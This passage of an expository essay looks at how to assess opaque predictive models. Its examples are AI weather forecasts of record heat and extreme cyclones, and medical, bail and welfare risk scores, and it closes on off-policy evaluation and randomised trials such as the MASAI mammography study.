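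The main objection is that a network's single forecast can be an average of several possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error will output the average, 39 °C. Whenever the temperature breaks the record, that forecast is 3 degrees too low, and if the hotter possibility were 44 °C, it would be 4 degrees too low. This pattern, which resembles a ceiling on the forecasts, would appear even if the network had the odds exactly right. An ensemble would show the 50% chance of a record. HRES follows one possible future rather than averaging over several.

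Scoring only the cases in which a record was broken also favours models that predict extremes too often, because it ignores their false alarms. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this, and HRES still did better than GraphCast when they looked only at cases in which both had forecast a record. Biegert and colleagues counted every day instead. They converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings.

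Wessel and colleagues used AI ensembles to test Zhang and colleagues' expectation more directly, and found it was wrong for heat records in 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked further beyond the old records, using a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast past a chosen threshold. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18% to 34% at the old heat record, and by 55% to 62% at a threshold two local standard deviations above that record.

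These percentages make the AI models look better at predicting extreme heat than they were. Only 28 cases passed the higher threshold, and most of the gain came from times when no such heat occurred, because the physics-based ensemble forecast it about eight times too often. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a hospital preparing for unprecedented heat also needs to know how often the model would miss it. The evidence is better for extreme cold, where all four AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble on the cold spells that occurred. Results for wind varied, and one small AI model did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble even at the old record.

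The ranking can also depend on which reconstruction of the weather the forecasts are measured against. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the single-forecast comparison for 2020 and found that the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's analysis. HRES predicted the strength of record winds better on either measure. The evidence therefore supports Zhang and colleagues' warning best for wind, and does not support it as a general claim about AI forecasts of record heat.

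### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A record-hot day in London may resemble an ordinary summer day in Seville, so a local record is not necessarily new to a network trained on the whole globe. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and removed from its training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on the remaining data and, for comparison, five on the full data and five on data missing a random quarter but still including the strong storms. They tested all the copies on 20 Category 5 storms from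 2018 to 2023.

The copies trained with strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The copies trained without them predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas the real storms went below 970. If a storm was already stronger than anything in their training data when the forecast began, these copies predicted it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in one day in 2023, but these copies predicted a moderate Category 3 storm.

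The usual scores did not reveal this failure. Copies of the model trained with and without the strong storms did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong ones. A check on physical consistency would not have shown which copy would predict a Category 5 storm either, because both violated the normal balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre.

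The researchers also trained versions on data that left out strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions correctly predicted that every test storm in the missing region would intensify, although they usually did less well than versions trained on all the data. Strong storms from outside the tropics had not helped in the same way. Their pressures fall just as low, but different processes drive them. Deciding whether a model's record covers a coming storm therefore requires some knowledge of storms, even if the network itself is not understood.

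*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) describes StormGen, a rainfall model trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows in its Texas data, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated storms similar in length and intensity to the ones left out. But the researchers had instructed it to generate extreme storms, so it did not have to predict that one was coming.

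Developers of working forecast models have no reason to remove strong cyclones from the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 cyclones that reached at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned the positions that each ensemble's members predicted into a probability map, then measured how much probability lay where the storm actually went. FGN did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, and the operational GenCast did better on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021–2023, GenCast did better than the ECMWF ensemble 68% of the time and FourCastNet 3 did better 58% of the time.

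FGN also located the strongest winds better, but both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in 2025, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The study covers only cyclones that formed, so it can't measure how often the models predict storms that never form. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on tracks.

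These findings are compatible with Sun and colleagues' experiment. The training data for GenCast and FGN included many strong cyclones, and the gains were mostly in predicting storm tracks. Even the FourCastNet copies trained without strong storms predicted tracks well, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. Both studies found that AI models tend to make strong storms too weak.

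### Accurate forecasts from the wrong dynamics

In physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that it is missing from AI weather models, in which tiny errors grow no faster than larger ones. They also trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's, which should be practically impossible because processes such as friction can't simply be reversed. Yet one network remained skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

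They trace both oddities, and part of the models' accuracy, to the coarse reanalysis data used for training, which leaves out the small, fast processes in which errors grow quickest. A network can learn the average effect of those processes on large weather systems without reproducing their rapid error growth. The version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with a 1-hour step had more realistic error growth but stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

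The 1-hour version also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up, and this comparison alone can't establish the cause. The researchers found better evidence in a simple simulated system, where they could control exactly what the training data contained. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid error growth, and their forecasts were about seven times less accurate.

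Someone deciding whether to evacuate need not reject an AI model's forecast just because the model doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. The decision depends on where the storm will be in a few days and how strong it will be, and forecasters can measure how well the model predicts both. If the missing effect made three-day forecasts of ordinary storms worse, the measured errors would be larger.

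The scores are much less informative about other uses of the same kind of model. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 100 years of simulated weather and used it to estimate how often extreme heatwaves would occur in France and the American Midwest. On its own, the network gave wrong estimates even for heatwaves that return every few decades. But its short-range forecasts were good enough to identify which runs of a physics-based simulation were heading towards extreme heat. By concentrating on those runs, the researchers accurately estimated the frequency of far rarer heatwaves. A city might reasonably use such a network to decide whether to open cooling centres on Thursday, but it should not rely on the network alone to decide how much heat its power grid must withstand over the next century.

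The weak peak winds in AI forecasts are a more practical problem for evacuations. If a town's rule is to leave when forecasters expect a Category 4 storm, a model that makes storms too weak will keep people at home when they should go. Forecasters can correct a bias measured on many past storms, or take the storm's track from the AI ensemble and its strength from the physics-based one. They can do either without understanding how the network works. But they have no past cases to help them correct the forecast for a storm unlike any in the training data, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment nothing in the network's output showed that it was failing. Running a physics-based model alongside it could at least show forecasters when the two disagree. Zhang and colleagues recommend paying for both kinds of model. That is still good advice, even though AI ensembles have since done better on record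 heat than those researchers expected.

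## From predicting an outcome to predicting the effect of an action

A doctor gives antibiotics to change what happens to the patient, whereas a town's decision to evacuate does not change the storm. Even a perfect forecast of the patient's outcome can be a bad guide to treatment, because that outcome already includes the effects of the treatment that patients usually get.

### Potential outcomes

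Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. For each patient, let Y(1) be the outcome if the doctor treats and Y(0) the outcome if the doctor does not. The causal effect of the treatment on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single patient, and researchers estimate averages instead. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the average over everyone, and the conditional average treatment effect is the average over only people with the same recorded characteristics.

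The sepsis network's 40% is the risk under whatever care past patients received, not the risk with antibiotics, Y(1), or without them, Y(0). If antibiotics would cut this patient's risk from 40% to 10%, the doctor should probably give them, but if they would cut it only to 39%, the side effects may outweigh the benefit. The network's test results on past patients would be equally good in both cases.

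Comparing treated patients with untreated ones does not reliably give the missing number, because the average outcome among those who were treated, E[Y | treated], can differ greatly from the average outcome if the hospital treated everyone, E[Y(1)]. For example, doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, which is the main reason patients there die more often than patients at home. Severity of illness is a confounder, a common cause of the past action and the outcome.

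Better prediction does not remove confounding. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, a forecast cannot establish the effect of an intervention, however accurate it is, without an assumption from outside the forecast. An analyst might assume that the records contain everything that influenced both doctors' treatment choices and patients' outcomes, or might know that chance decided who got the treatment, as in a randomised trial. Using a consequence of the outcome as an input can improve the forecast but distort the causal estimate.

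### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't require a causal estimate. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that economists had neglected these decisions. They compared someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The person with the umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, while the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

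Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Kleinberg and colleagues split the gain from the action into two terms:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. If that value depends on the outcome, the decision maker needs a forecast of Y. The second term is the value of a change in the outcome multiplied by ∂Y/∂X₀, the causal effect of the action on the outcome.

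Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 10. Taking the umbrella then gains you 9 if it rains and loses you 1 if it stays dry. Umbrellas have no effect on rain, so the chance of rain, *p*, is the same whether or not you take one. The average gain from taking it is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1, so taking it makes sense when *p* is above 10%. An opaque model can supply *p*, and its test record is good evidence for the decision.

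Suppose rain is worth 1,000 to a village and the rain dance costs 50. (Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the cost, which makes the first term zero.) The first term is −50 whether or not it rains, so a forecast does not help to estimate it. The second term is 1,000 times the increase in the chance of rain that the dance causes, so the dance is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than five percentage points.

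Suppose the villagers have always danced when clouds gathered, and it rained after 60% of the dances and on 10% of other days. A model trained on these records with "dance today" as an input will forecast rain well and pass a held-out test. Anyone who took the difference between its forecasts as the effect of dancing would conclude that a dance raises the chance of rain by 50 percentage points. The true effect is zero, because the clouds are a confounder that leads to both the dancing and the rain.

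Kleinberg and colleagues' main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it helps only patients who live long enough to benefit. The researchers studied 98,090 patients in Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, who had the operation in 2010, training a model on two thirds of them and testing it on the rest. About 4% of all the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 43.5% of the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest. (The paper's text gives 56%, which does not fit its other figures.) The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused them, and counting them would have brought the second term back in.

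Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other patients who qualified for surgery but had not had it. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much surgery would have helped those people, which the test of the mortality forecast did not measure. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain. Physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This is some reassurance, although these measures show how much treatment patients had sought, and the benefit of surgery could still differ.

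### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

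The project was also trying out a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the rule. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get to hospital quickly, where staff treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. This care apparently worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The explanation was an informed guess, and neither account reports anyone measuring it.

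The researchers were fairly sure that the networks had learned the same pattern, because they were trained on the same data. The pattern correctly predicted deaths under usual care. But using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

A held-out test would not catch this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 past patients whose records it kept out of the training data.

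| Patients | Number | Past care | Deaths | Model's forecast | Deaths if all had stayed at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no asthma | 6,000 | Home | 120 | 2% | 120 |
| 65 or over, no asthma | 3,000 | Ordinary ward | 750 | 25% | 1,050 |
| Asthma | 1,000 | Intensive care | 40 | 4% | 200 |

The model passes easily, with perfect calibration in all three groups and an AUC of about 0.80. The hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 5%. This includes all 1,000 patients with asthma, and 200 of them die instead of 40. A larger test would not have revealed the problem, because 4% of asthma patients die under the usual care, as the model predicts.

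Comparing death rates would also mislead the hospital. Of the 4,000 patients it admitted, 790 (almost 20%) died, compared with 2% of those who stayed at home. Hospital care would therefore appear to increase deaths, although it saved 460 lives. An analyst could reduce the confounding by comparing similar patients, such as older patients in hospital with older patients at home, but only if some patients of each kind were admitted and others stayed at home. This hospital admitted every patient with asthma, so its records contain no evidence of what happens to such patients at home.

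The researchers on the real project knew of possible fixes for the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could change its single weight for asthma.

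Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found more patterns of this kind. They trained a new model on one of the old data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model adds up a separate curve for each characteristic and a few terms for pairs of characteristics, all of which doctors can inspect. Its AUC was 0.86, slightly better than logistic regression or random forests. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, as asthma did. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also got earlier and more aggressive care.

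Doctors who can read the model can find the suspicious curve, but the model doesn't show them how patients with asthma would fare at home. If they redraw the curve by hand, the new value comes from their medical knowledge. A test on past records would count the correction as an error. In the invented hospital, a model that gave asthma patients their true 20% risk at home would look badly calibrated, because only 4% of them died.

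The uncorrected model can still be right for another purpose. Caruana points out that an insurance company needs to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, so it should use the lower predicted risk for patients with asthma.

### Bail in New York City

In bail decisions, the effect of the action seems easier to work out. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court. A defendant in jail cannot fail to appear, so jailing someone with a 30% risk of absence lowers that risk from 30% to zero. Detention therefore has the largest effect on the people most likely to be absent, at least for this one outcome.

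Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this feature in a study that the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarises. They trained a model on more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict failure to appear from the case information available to judges. They then considered what would have happened if the city had jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk. They estimated that failures to appear would fall by 24.7% and other crimes by 11.1% with the same number of people in jail, or that the city could jail 42% fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. Judges had released about half of the defendants in the riskiest 1%.

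Nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have come back to court if they had been released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants, each of whom the model gives a 20% risk of failing to appear. The judge releases 70 and jails 30. Of the 70, 14 fail to appear, as predicted. If the 30 in jail were like the rest, six of them would have failed to appear if released. But the judge may have jailed them for something missing from the records, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. From the records alone, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

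A more lenient judge's cases can narrow this range. Within a given courtroom and shift, New York cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so two judges see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge also has 100 defendants with a 20% forecast and releases 90, of whom 20 fail to appear. If the judge had released all 100, between 20 and 30 would have failed to appear, depending on what the ten in jail would have done. The same range should apply to the strict judge's 100 defendants, apart from chance differences. Since 14 of the defendants the strict judge released failed to appear, between six and 16 of the 30 in jail would have done so if released.

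Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made one comparison that did not require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, and used the model to select the riskiest for detention until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The model's choices would have led to less crime than the stricter judges' did. The estimates of 24.7% and 42% are less secure because the model would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to infer those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records.

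The other main objection is that judges may have aims besides preventing failures to appear. A judge who releases a mother of small children despite a high risk that she will miss court may have predicted that risk correctly and decided that jailing her would do too much harm. Under a model scored on failure to appear, the release would count as a mistake. The bail researchers considered one other aim. When they required that Black and Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of people in jail than of all defendants, failures to appear fell by 23.0% instead of 24.7%. That constraint therefore reduced the benefit only slightly, but the result doesn't show how much other aims would reduce it.

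Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, addressed both objections with the same data. They compared lenient and strict judges to limit what the missing outcomes could be. They counted a judge as making systematic mistakes only if no private information, and no set of preferences of the kind they allowed, could justify the judge's decisions. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges made such mistakes, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

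This is good evidence that a model could help some judges, but it depends on assumptions about what judges value. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several sets of assumptions. In one, judges could care directly about a defendant's race and age, and in another about race and whether the charge was a felony. Everything else could affect a judge's decision only through the predicted risk. They acknowledge that without some such restriction, any set of decisions could be rational. If judges care about family circumstances that the records omit, some of the apparent mistakes may be deliberate. New York also changed its bail rules in 2019, so the findings may not describe its courts today.

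Detention can also have effects that a forecast of court appearance leaves out. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, objects to extending the umbrella example to decisions about jail. Using court records from Philadelphia, Laufer found evidence that prison sentences make later convictions more likely, even after allowing for known risk factors. If time in jail before trial has a similar effect, detention could prevent some crimes before the trial and cause others after it. Laufer's estimate may be confounded, since judges may use information that is not in the records to correctly identify people likely to reoffend, and imprison them.

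New York City later gave its judges a scoring tool of its own. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports preliminary data in which the tool's recommendations matched how likely defendants were to return to court. This supports the tool's forecasts, but to learn whether the tool improved decisions, the city would also need to know what its judges would have decided without it.

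### Accurate forecasts of the wrong outcome

The bail model predicted something judges want to prevent, but Optum's ImpactPro predicted what patients' care would cost instead of how much care they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so by that standard the forecasts were fair and accurate. But because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

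A more representative test set would not have revealed the disparity if the test still measured how well the model predicted cost. The researchers found the problem by comparing the model's scores with patients' health rather than cost. They needed to know what the model had been trained to predict, but not how it worked.

Courts have a similar problem with models that predict reoffending. These models usually learn from new arrests, because the authorities have no record of undetected crimes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* notes that arrest rates differ by race even for some crimes that Black and white people commit at similar rates. A model can therefore predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about who reoffends.

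Child welfare agencies can't directly measure harm to children either. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, was built to predict placement in foster care as a stand-in for harm. Its builders defended this choice by showing that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. This check is useful because hospital visits, unlike foster placements, don't depend on the agency's decisions. If the agency had been too quick to remove children from certain families, a model trained on placements would learn to flag those families, and a test on placements would count those flags as correct. The hospital data make it less likely that the scores reflect only the agency's habits, but they can't rule out that some families' scores are too high.

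### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Defenders of predictive models can accept all this and reply that many decisions need only a ranking. A city with 20 restaurant inspectors can decide where to send them first without knowing the exact effect of each visit. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They called each one a "free lunch", meaning large public benefits at no net cost to the government. Even so, they recommended more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion of these programmes.

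The defence works if the people at highest risk also gain most from help. They do, for example, if a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and a 4% risk by one. A doctor with too few doses for everyone would save the most lives by treating the patients at highest risk, and would not need to know the exact fraction.

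Raji and colleagues write the two ways of choosing people as separate rules. Ranking by risk means helping those for whom E[Y(0) | X] is above some threshold, where X stands for a person's recorded characteristics and Y(0) is the outcome without help. Ranking by benefit means helping those for whom E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] is above a threshold, with Y scored so that a higher number is better. (If Y is a harm such as death, the order of subtraction has to be reversed.)

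Their main example is the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American homelessness services use to decide who gets help first. It assesses how vulnerable people are, which Raji and colleagues describe as the chance that they will be homeless again within two years without additional housing support. Suppose a city has 100 places in a support programme and two groups of applicants:

| Group | Homeless again without support | Homeless again with support | Cases prevented by 100 places |
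|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 10% | 20 |

Using perfect risk predictions to allocate the places would send all 100 to the high-risk group and prevent five cases, while giving them to the medium-risk group would prevent 20. The high-risk applicants may have addictions or illnesses that a modest programme cannot deal with, and predicting their risk more accurately would not make the programme work for them.

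Joint replacement is a real case in which the people at highest risk of dying gain least. A patient who will die within months gets little from a new knee, even if the old one is very painful. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used a high risk of death as a reason against surgery, which they could do because they already understood why surgery helps and how long recovery takes. The same prediction might be a reason to offer a patient more care of another kind, such as pain relief.

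The pneumonia example goes wrong in a different way, because the model's forecasts already include the benefit of intensive care. In the invented hospital, admission lowers the death rate by 16 percentage points for patients with asthma and by ten for older patients, yet the model ranks the asthma patients well below the older ones in risk. If it had predicted the risk of death at home, it would have given 20% for asthma patients and 35% for older patients, and the hospital would have admitted both groups. The ranking by risk would still differ from the ranking by benefit, but that would not matter with enough beds for both groups.

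Ranking by benefit requires an estimate of what would happen both with and without help, but past records often contain only one of these for people of a given kind. Even with good data, a benefit is usually harder to estimate than a risk, so a noisy ranking by benefit may do worse than an accurate ranking by risk. There are also moral reasons to put people in the greatest need first, even if the same money would prevent more cases elsewhere. Raji and colleagues don't insist on either rule, but they want organisations to choose one openly instead of adopting whichever rule comes with the tool they buy.

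They also suggest looking beyond the choice of whom to help. If a programme does little for the people at highest risk, a city could offer them more intensive support. It could also add places, which may do more good than a more accurate model. Similarly, a warning that a student may drop out helps only if the school can then do something that works, and the evidence from education is consistent with this. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that warnings from Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on students' success. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, by contrast, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The studies involved different students and methods, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap in results.

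## Testing the recommendations instead of the predictions

The hospital can measure how patients fare when doctors follow the sepsis network's recommendations, so doctors don't have to guess from its forecasts what antibiotics would do. This tests a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each case, such as giving antibiotics to every patient with a score above 30%. The test works the same way whether or not anyone knows how the network arrives at its scores.

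### Estimating a policy from past decisions

The cheapest way to test a model's recommendations is off-policy evaluation, which uses records of past decisions to estimate how a different policy would have performed. This is possible because doctors sometimes happened to do what the model would have recommended.

For each past patient *i*, let Xᵢ be the recorded characteristics, Aᵢ the action the doctor took, and Yᵢ the outcome (1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise). Let p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) be the probability that doctors chose that action for a patient with those characteristics, and let π(Xᵢ) be the action that the new policy recommends. The inverse-probability estimate of the recovery rate under the new policy is

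V(π) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ / p(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

The term 1[Aᵢ = π(Xᵢ)] is 1 if the doctor's action matches the recommendation and 0 if it doesn't, so only patients with a match count. Dividing by the probability of the doctor's action makes up for the patients left out. If doctors gave antibiotics to 40% of similar patients, each treated patient counts as 2.5 such patients.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients. The model recommends antibiotics for the 500 with high scores and waiting for the 500 with low scores.

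| Model's recommendation | Doctor's action | Patients | Recovered | Probability of that action | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | Antibiotics | 200 | 160 | 0.4 | 160 / 0.4 = 400 |
| Antibiotics | Wait | 300 | 180 | 0.6 | 0 (no match) |
| Wait | Wait | 400 | 380 | 0.8 | 380 / 0.8 = 475 |
| Wait | Antibiotics | 100 | 95 | 0.2 | 0 (no match) |

Of the 1,000 patients, 815 (81.5%) recovered under the doctors' own decisions. The estimate for the model's policy is (400 + 475) / 1,000, or 87.5%. The plain recovery rate among the 600 matching patients is 90%, which is too high as an estimate for the policy because two thirds of them had low scores, compared with half of all patients.

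The estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. First, doctors sometimes took each recommended action with the kind of patient for whom the model recommends it. Second, there was no confounding from unrecorded factors that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Suppose the doctors gave antibiotics to the high-score patients who looked worst, and nobody recorded how patients looked. The 80% recovery rate among those they treated would then understate how well antibiotics would work for the other 300. If the doctors instead withheld antibiotics from patients too frail to benefit, 80% would be too high, but the table would look the same.

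The estimate is too imprecise to be useful when the model recommends something doctors rarely tried. Suppose they gave antibiotics to only 1% of the high-score patients, which is five people. Each of the five stands for 100 patients. The estimate is 97.5% if all five recovered, 87.5% if four did and 77.5% if three did. If the true recovery rate with antibiotics is 80%, the chances of these results are 33%, 41% and 20%. One patient's outcome therefore moves the estimate by ten percentage points, about the whole benefit of the policy in this example. If nine patients had happened to get antibiotics and all had recovered, the formula would give an impossible recovery rate of 137.5%.

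Analysts can cap the weights or fill the gaps with another model's forecasts, but the answer then depends on a guess about patients for whom there is little evidence. This limitation is serious because an opaque model is most valuable when it recommends something experts would not have thought of. Automation can make the problem worse. Raji and colleagues point out that a tool's output is usually a fixed function of a person's recorded characteristics. If staff always follow it, the new records will contain no similar people who got a different decision.

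The designers of a Swiss system for recommending programmes to unemployed people had trouble with both conditions. According to *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009), they left out support for self-employment partly because it was rare. They also merged dozens of types of programme into six to eight categories, partly because some courses had very few past participants. They limited the system to people aged 25 to 55, partly because they lacked good data on older jobseekers' health, which could affect both the choice of programme and the chance of finding work.

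### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial satisfies both conditions by design. Researchers randomly assign patients to model-guided or usual care, so there are no hidden reasons for the choice, and similar patients end up in both groups. The difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the effect of the policy. As with a held-out test, the margin of error depends mainly on the number of cases, and the calculation doesn't require knowing why one group did better.

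A trial also captures the effects of how staff use a recommendation, which they may ignore, misread or lose time over. Raji and colleagues stress that a tool can affect outcomes only by changing decisions, since telling someone that a risk is 80% does not lower it.

Comparing results before and after adopting a tool is easier than running a trial, but much less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment. They also warn that such tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, which makes it hard to know how much of a change the tool caused.

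Doctors have long accepted drugs on the evidence of trials alone. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial in which 55 patients with tuberculosis got streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 got only bed rest. After six months, four patients in the streptomycin group had died, compared with 14 in the other group. Doctors used the drug for years before biochemists worked out how it disrupts protein production in bacteria. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, but researchers still haven't settled how it works. The philosopher Alex John London used lithium and aspirin in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) to argue that doctors already rely responsibly on treatments they can't explain, and can do the same with opaque models. Aspirin is the weaker example, because people took it for decades before anyone tested it in randomised trials.

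A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats predicted sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Streptomycin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight. A model also makes many different recommendations, some of which may do harm even if following them helps on average. The evidence also has to show what happens when people act on the recommendations. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, urge regulators to rely on validation where explaining a model is not feasible, but they mostly mean checking that its outputs are reliable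 and consistent. The pneumonia networks that rated patients with asthma as low-risk could have passed such a check.

### Mammograms in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a policy for reading mammograms in 105,934 women. Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed within about two years of a screening that did not detect them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the numbers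 of cancers that screening detected.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI policy also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The researchers had designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the AI policy passed narrowly, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

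The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real because most of them were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but it is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

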